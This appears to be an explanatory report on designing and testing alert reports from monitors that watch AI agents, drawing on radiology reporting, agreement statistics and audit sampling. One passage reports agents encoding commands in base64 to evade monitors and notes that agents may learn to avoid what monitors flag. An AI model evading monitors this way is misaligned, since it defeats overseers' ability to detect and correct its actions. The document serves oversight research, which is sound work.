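In March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues published a second experiment using the same brain-bleed case. In both versions, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly concluded there was no bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and again after seeing the flag, and reached the same conclusion both times.

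*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the study's preprint, reports results for 282 participants. About 75% (106 of 142) sided with the patient when the radiologist did one reading, compared with 53% (74 of 140) when the radiologist did two. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percentage points, so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain. The radiologist who did two readings fared about as well as the one who used no AI in the earlier experiment.

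It isn't clear why the second reading helped. The radiologist in that version read the scan twice and also formed an opinion before seeing the flag, and either could have made the radiologist seem more careful. Separating the two would require a third version in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) also notes that nobody knows whether two readings would help when the AI misses the problem too.

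Reading every scan twice takes time, but reading it only once also has drawbacks. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, co-author Grayson Baird argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a flag they wrongly dismissed can become evidence against them. If they accept false flags to protect themselves, patients get unnecessary tests. A company's reviewers would find it even harder to read the log before the alert, because the monitor is meant to save them from reading most logs.

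### From mock juries to real ones

Participants in these experiments read a short description and answered one question on their own, whereas jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case. Jurors may also have to decide whether the mistake caused the injury and how much money to award. A radiologist could breach the duty of care and still win if the patient's illness would have taken the same course anyway, as the defence argued in South Carolina.

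Most claims never reach a jury. The researchers used invented cases partly because most real ones settle privately or take years to finish. Lawyers consider what a jury might decide when they negotiate a settlement, so jurors' opinions can affect settled claims too, but the experiments can't show by how much. The experiments also begin after the patient has sued, so they can't show whether AI flags or better reports would change how many patients sue.

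Neither experiment changed the format of the radiologist's report. Researchers could test the effect of format fairly cheaply by giving mock jurors the same missed-cancer case with either a BI-RADS category or a free-text report. The results apply even less directly to people who review AI monitors' alerts, because a company's reviewer doesn't owe anyone a doctor's duty of care, and a court would have no long-established profession to compare them with when deciding what a careful reviewer should have done.

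## What should an alert report contain, and how could it be tested?

An alert should have separate fields for the type of problem, confidence, severity and urgency. It should also recommend an action and quote the agent's record. Radiology is a good model for some of this, especially its practice of checking each category against outcomes. But AI alerts differ from breast scans in ways that affect both the format and how to test it.

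### Where the radiology comparison breaks

Many alerts never get as clear an answer as a biopsy usually gives about cancer. Network logs can show whether a file left the company, but no equivalent test can show whether an agent was manipulative, and people who read the same transcript often disagree. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, paid annotators answered yes/no questions about conversations. When two of them rated the same transcript, they agreed on 68% of answers, with a kappa of only 0.27.

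Some disputes were about definitions. For example, when judging whether an agent had offered to change its proposal, the study's scorer counted an offer made at any point, but annotators counted only offers made before the other agent turned the proposal down.

People agree much better on narrow questions about single actions. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators labelled each step of a computer-using agent as aligned or as one of three kinds of misalignment, with a kappa of 0.84.

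A company can replace the biopsy with a panel's vote, but some cases will have no majority. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) tested an AI agent that sorts readings from patients at home into four levels of severity. Three reviewers rated 500 cases. In 33 cases, all three chose different levels, so the researchers left those cases out when they measured accuracy. The agent matched the majority in 324 of the other 467 cases (69%). Counting the 33 as failures would lower that to 65%. A company that audits its alerts should report disputed cases as a separate group, because leaving out the hardest cases makes a monitor look more accurate than it is.

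An AI agent may also learn to avoid whatever its monitor flags, whereas tumours don't change shape when radiologists publish a list of suspicious shapes. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a March 2026 post by an OpenAI researcher, lists misbehaviour that the company found in its own agents, including encoding commands in base64, which turns readable text into a string of letters and digits, to get around monitors.

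Monitors also change quickly. BI-RADS kept the same probability bands from 2013 to 2025, so radiologists had years to collect outcomes. OpenAI's monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking when the company's post appeared, and a PPV measured for that model would not be a good estimate of its successor's PPV.

Most of radiology's agreement studies are also a poor model for testing alerts, because they measure whether radiologists who look at the same image choose the same category. With AI alerts, the monitor chooses the category, and the concern is that the reviewer will misread it. Radiology has paid less attention to the people who read its reports. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports*, a review of international guidelines, found that the guidelines rarely address what referring clinicians and patients want from a report.

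### Existing attempts

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) has the most developed rules for sorting agent alerts. It adapts four severity levels from a US military safety standard and assigns a response to each.

| Level | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The whole process is unreliable | Stop automated processing and escalate at once |
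| L2, critical | Results are materially wrong or miss something important | A person reviews them before anyone relies on them |
| L3, marginal | Results are worse but usable | Check a sample periodically |
| L4, negligible | Almost no effect | Handle automatically or defer |

Rules for deciding which findings go to human reviewers were tested on 220 runs of an agent that audits the accounts of fictional companies. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, and only 243 of them went to reviewers under the rules.

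That 98% reduction is less impressive than it sounds. Of the 243 findings, 220 came from a single check that fired once in every run because the simulator had counted hidden files as documents. Boston and colleagues also planted an error in 100 of the runs, but the monitors' findings looked the same with and without it. They explain that broken components in the agent hid the planted errors, and they sensibly argue that a company should repair such faults first. The test shows that the rules reduce the number of alerts, but not that the right alerts reach people.

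The tested rules also used only severity, leaving out two factors in the full design, probability and exposure (how widely a failure spreads). They would send alert B to a person whether its probability was 8% or 0.008%. Each level also determines the response, a link that BI-RADS loosened in 2013.

Other researchers have written instructions for models that review agents' work, and these contain useful parts of a format:

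- *AgentLens* (2026) requires a category, a severity, a frequency (once or repeated) and a short quotation for each problem a coding agent causes. It doesn't require a confidence.
- *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) forbids the model to report a problem that it can't support with a quotation. The model must also combine incidents that the same fix would prevent. That rule would have turned Boston's 220 repeated findings into one, leaving people with 24 items instead of 243.
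- *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), on security alerts, reserves a confidence of 0.8 or more for verdicts with direct evidence. The rule matters because a verdict of "false positive" closes the alert, perhaps without any person seeing it.

Tying high confidence to direct evidence should make scores more consistent, but someone still has to check their calibration.

Even formats with separate fields can define them badly. An older version of the security company Query's data format, *finding (0)*, defined confidence as "the confidence of the reported event severity", which a reader could easily mistake for a second severity rating. Query's *Detection Finding* defines confidence more clearly, as the accuracy of the rule that produced the finding.

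### A proposed format

The format below is an original synthesis of the evidence on monitors, radiology reports and the people who read them. Nobody has tested it.

| Field | What it contains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type of problem | An act from a fixed list, with an "other" option | People agree more about acts than about motives |
| Confidence | A percentage for a stated event, then the audited PPV of similar alerts | The monitor's own number may be badly calibrated |
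| Severity | One of four levels on a written scale with examples | People disagree about harm, and no later test settles it |
| Urgency | A deadline and what the reviewer can still prevent | Likelihood and harm don't show how much time is left |
| Recommended action | What to do and who should do it | A company can advise early action without inflating the confidence |
| Evidence | Quotations from the log and the user's instructions | The reviewer can check the claim without reading the whole log |
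| Cannot assess | A value for any field, with what is missing and who can supply it | A blank or a zero can look like good news |
| Versions | The monitor's model, prompt and cut-off, and the agent's version | An audit applies only to the setup that people audited |

An alert report should give the counts behind the audited PPV, because 1 real alert in 10 and 30 in 300 are both 10%, but the second is much stronger evidence. If the monitor estimates an 8% chance that an alert is real, but only 2% of similar alerts have been real, the reviewer should go by the 2%.

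Severity needs the most careful definitions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed problems from 20,574 real coding sessions. Two people agreed on how severe the damage was 71% of the time, and a model matched the final human answer only 64% of the time. A company could start with a severity scale like the paper's and replace the examples with cases from its own work.

| Level | Harm if the problem is real | Example |
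|---|---|---|
| ■□□□ Low | Someone can correct it in minutes | The agent uses the wrong date format |
| ■■□□ Moderate | The company loses work or money that it can recover | The agent deletes a folder that has a backup |
| ■■■□ High | It harms a customer, or is hard to reverse | The agent sends one customer's invoice to another |
| ■■■■ Critical | It harms many people, or is permanent | The agent publishes the customer database |

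The squares are meant to keep reviewers from mistaking a severity level for a percentage. Akl, Maroun and colleagues (2007), in *Symbols were superior to numbers for presenting strength of recommendations*, tested a similar idea on 84 people in a community health programme. When symbols showed how strong a medical recommendation was, 74% of people understood them, compared with 14% for numbers. But the patient groups in *What do patients and the public know about clinical practice guidelines* struggled with rows of plus signs that stood for the quality of evidence, so each row of squares has a word beside it.

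The Common Alerting Protocol is only a partial model for reporting urgency. OASIS defines the protocol's urgency values from "immediate" to "past", where "past" means that nobody needs to respond any longer. That doesn't fit a leak that ended yesterday, because the company may still have to warn its customers. A deadline for a specific step is more useful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends placing human checks where a person can still change the outcome.

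The protocol handles missing information well by requiring urgency, severity and certainty and providing an "unknown" value for each. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a database of agents' past failures, likewise records unsupported facts as missing. The value for missing information should be a word rather than a number. Query's format codes unknown confidence as 0 and low confidence as 1, which can lead to the same sorting mistake as BI-RADS category 0.

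Quotations make an alert easier to check, but a model can misquote. Software can catch this by searching the log for the exact words, as long as the company has kept the log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public incident reports usually lack an agent's chain of thought and browsing history, and recommends that developers retain such records for investigators.

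The versions field has a precedent in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), whose incident form includes the name and version of each model involved. Live alerts also need the monitor's version, since an error in the monitor may have caused the alert.

### The two alerts in full

Here are alerts A and B in this format, with invented details.

| Field | Alert A | Alert B |
|---|---|---|
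| Type of problem | Ignored a formatting instruction | Sent customer records outside the company |
| Confidence | 95% that the document breaks the instruction. Audit: 186 of 200 similar alerts were real (93%) | 8% that the file contains real customer records. Audit: 21 of 300 similar alerts were real (7%) |
| Severity if real | ■□□□ Low | ■■■■ Critical |
| Urgency | By 17:00, when the team will use the document | Now, while the upload is still running |
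| Recommended action | Document owner: correct the dates. Let the agent continue | Reviewer: pause the upload and open the file. Call the security team if the records are real |
| Evidence | User: "Write dates as day, month, year." Document, page 2: "March 14, 2026" | User: "Send the vendor the test file." Agent, 14:02: began uploading `clients_final.csv` to the vendor's server |
| Cannot assess | Nothing | What the file contains. The reviewer can open it |
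| Versions | Format monitor 2.3, agent 5.1 | Data monitor 4.0, agent 5.1 |

A reviewer can see from Alert B's evidence why the probability is low. The user asked the agent to send a file, and the only doubt is whether the agent chose the right one. Pausing the upload for a minute does little harm, so it is worth doing at a probability of 8%.

### Would more fields slow reviewers down?

More detailed reports would probably slow reviewers down at first. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took about twice as long over prompts that included more facts, but they also approved fewer unsafe requests.

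A fuller alert takes longer to read, but it can save time overall if it spares the reviewer from opening the log. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 alerts a day and each takes 20 seconds longer to read, which adds about 67 minutes. If the quotations in the alerts let the reviewer skip 20 logs they would otherwise have opened, the reviewer saves time overall when those logs would have taken more than 3 minutes and 20 seconds each, and many agent logs take much longer than that.

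A dashboard could also help by showing the evidence straight away and hiding the versions until the reviewer wants them. The reviewer doesn't have to fill in any of these fields, unlike the trainee radiologists who wrote worse reports when they used menus.

However, speed is a poor goal on its own. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new display that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. If the fuller alerts take longer overall, a company can treat that as a staffing problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and, when alerts exceed it, slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers.

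### Testing whether people misread the alert

A fair test would give three groups of reviewers the same cases and evidence, but a different alert format for each group. The first group would see one priority score, the second would see confidence and severity separately, and the third would see both fields plus a recommended action. Each reviewer should use only one format, because someone who had seen confidence and severity separately might try to infer both from the single score.

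After deciding what to do about an alert, the reviewer would say how likely the problem is to be real and how bad it would be if it were. The researchers would vary one fact at a time. In a case like alert B, they could keep the displayed confidence at 8% and change the number of customer records from 3 to 30,000, or keep the number of records the same and change the confidence from 8% to 60%. Each reviewer would see only one version of a case.

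Suppose the average answers in one group looked like this, with harm on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Confidence 8% | Confidence 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 records | Likelihood 10%, harm 20 | Likelihood 58%, harm 27 |
| 30,000 records | Likelihood 16%, harm 85 | Likelihood 66%, harm 90 |

The displayed confidence is the same within each column, so judged likelihood should be too. Instead it rises by 6 percentage points in the first column and 8 in the second, giving an average severity effect of 7. Judged harm should stay the same within each row, but it rises by 7 and 5 points, an average of 6. If these shifts were much smaller with separate fields than with a single score, the separate fields would be helping reviewers judge likelihood and harm independently.

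Reviewers need to know that the displayed confidence already accounts for file size. Otherwise they could reasonably suspect that a larger file is more or less likely to be a mistake. Asking the two questions might also prompt reviewers to separate the facts, so some reviewers in each group should make decisions without answering them.

This part of the test needs many reviewers. If the shift varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of 20 points, the test needs about 63 reviewers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two formats. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 250 per group. Few companies have that many reviewers, so researchers could start with online volunteers and then run a smaller test with professionals.

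The third group is there because a recommendation can change what people do without changing what they understand. In *Do clinicians want recommendations* (2018), Neumann, Alonso-Coello and colleagues gave 496 clinicians in ten countries summaries of medical evidence with or without a recommendation. In a scenario about a bird flu drug, 79% of those who saw the recommendation would have used the drug, compared with 54% of those who saw only the evidence, but in both groups 39% answered all four questions about the evidence correctly. In a scenario about compression stockings for travellers, those who saw the recommendation did worse on the questions (44% against 57%).

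An action field might therefore improve decisions even if reviewers still confuse likelihood with harm. That confusion would matter only when the recommended action was wrong, so the test should include some cases with a bad recommendation and measure how many reviewers follow it.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers should calculate kappa separately for each field, since people may agree on the type of problem but not on its severity. When real problems are rare, they should also report more than kappa. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 alerts and each escalates 5, with none in common. They agree on 990 alerts, or 99%, but kappa is about −0.005. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that judged coding agents. One model's kappa with human annotators was 0.85 for file-reading violations but slightly below zero for two rare kinds of violation.

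In the invented example, the low kappa reflects a real problem, because the reviewers never escalated the same alert. But they escalated so few alerts that escalating just one in common would raise kappa to about 0.2. Researchers could get a more stable kappa by measuring agreement on a separate set in which about half the alerts are real.

For severity, a weighted kappa makes more sense because it gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of whether models flatter their users, raters chose the same severity level on a four-point scale only 53% to 55% of the time, but more than 91% of their ratings were within one level of each other.

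Weighting can also hide a fault in one part of the scale. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026), a person checked a sample of labels that a model had assigned. The person accepted every yes/no label but corrected 16 severity ratings, including 15 of the 19 at level 4 on the five-point scale. The ordinary kappa for severity was still 0.80, and the most heavily weighted version was a nearly perfect 0.97. Researchers testing an alert format should therefore report agreement at each level, particularly at the boundary where an alert goes to a more senior person.

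### Measuring missed harms

The most important result is how many real problems reviewers dismiss. Reviewers' confidence doesn't show this, since in *Looks Fine to Me* it barely changed between tasks where people caught many defects and tasks where they caught few. To measure it, the researchers need to mix cases with known answers into the ordinary alerts at a realistic rate.

The rate matters because people miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms with known diagnoses, half of them with cancer, to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. About 1% of all the mammograms read in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases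 had cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal screening.

The setting changed along with the rate, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But the radiologists did worse with what they thought were real patients, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. A test of AI alerts in which half the cases are real problems could easily make every format look safer than it is.

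The test must be much larger if the share of alerts that are real is realistically low. To tell a 30% miss rate from a 12% one, researchers would need about 80 real cases for each format. If 1% of alerts are real, that means 8,000 alerts per format, which would take eight reviewers a week at 200 alerts each per day.

Adding more known cases would be quicker but would change how people behave. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports two small laboratory experiments in which extra known targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People found more targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing evidence that they had become better at distinguishing images with a target from those without. In the first experiment, they spent an average of 22.8 seconds before deciding that an image was clear, compared with 13.5 seconds without the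 extra targets. Frequent known cases would therefore distort both the miss rate and the time per alert.

A test case has to look real to reviewers without causing them to shut down a live system. The radiologists in Evans's study learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report. A company could likewise keep an "exercise" label hidden on the alert until the reviewer chooses to stop the agent or escalate.

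### Auditing alerts after deployment

Once a company adopts the format, it has to keep the audited PPVs up to date. To do this, it draws a random sample of alerts from each band of confidence, including alerts that reviewers dismissed, and has someone investigate each one without seeing the monitor's score. The company needs its own archive of alerts for this, because a vendor's records may be incomplete. OpenAI, for example, warns customers that its system for delivering and retrieving alerts doesn't provide a complete audit history.

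Checking only alerts can't show what the monitor missed. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* says that OpenAI's monitor consistently did better than employees' reports of problems. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice. Estimating the miss rate requires sampling actions that nobody flagged.

Because real problems are rare among unflagged actions, auditors should sample some groups more heavily than others. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes one method, in which auditors divide the cases into groups and then concentrate on the cases in each group that are most likely to be errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says the sample must also include the kinds of cases where the monitor is likely to fail. Encoded commands would be an obvious choice.

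Each checked case then counts for all the cases it represents. If auditors check 200 of 400 alerts, each one counts as two. *TriDrive* (2026) uses this method to estimate how many dangerous events a driver-monitoring system catches:

detection rate = weighted count of real problems that the monitor flagged ÷ weighted count of all real problems

Here is an invented audit of a million actions.

| Group | Actions | Checked | Real problems found | Each counts as | Estimated real problems |
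|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, confidence 50% or more | 400 | 200 | 140 | 2 | 280 |
| Flagged, confidence 5% to 50% | 4,600 | 460 | 46 | 10 | 460 |
| Not flagged, score just below the cut-off | 45,000 | 900 | 3 | 50 | 150 |
| Not flagged, low score | 950,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 950 | 0 |

Real problems make up 70% of the alerts in the top band and 10% in the next. The monitor flagged an estimated 740 of 890 real problems, so it seems to catch 83% of them.

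The last row makes that figure very uncertain. Finding no problems in 1,000 random actions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 2,850 missed problems among the 950,000. The detection rate could then be as low as 20%. Checking 10,000 of those actions and finding no problems would lower the maximum to about 285 missed problems and raise the minimum detection rate to 63%. Having people read that many logs would be impractical for most companies, so they might have a different model read them first and send people only the suspicious ones. The estimate would still leave out any problems that both models missed.

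When the company changes its monitor, the old PPVs no longer apply. The new monitor's alerts should show "cannot assess" in place of the audited PPV until people have checked enough of its alerts. The company can shorten this period by running the new monitor on cases people have already checked, although those cases won't include tricks the company's agents have learned since.
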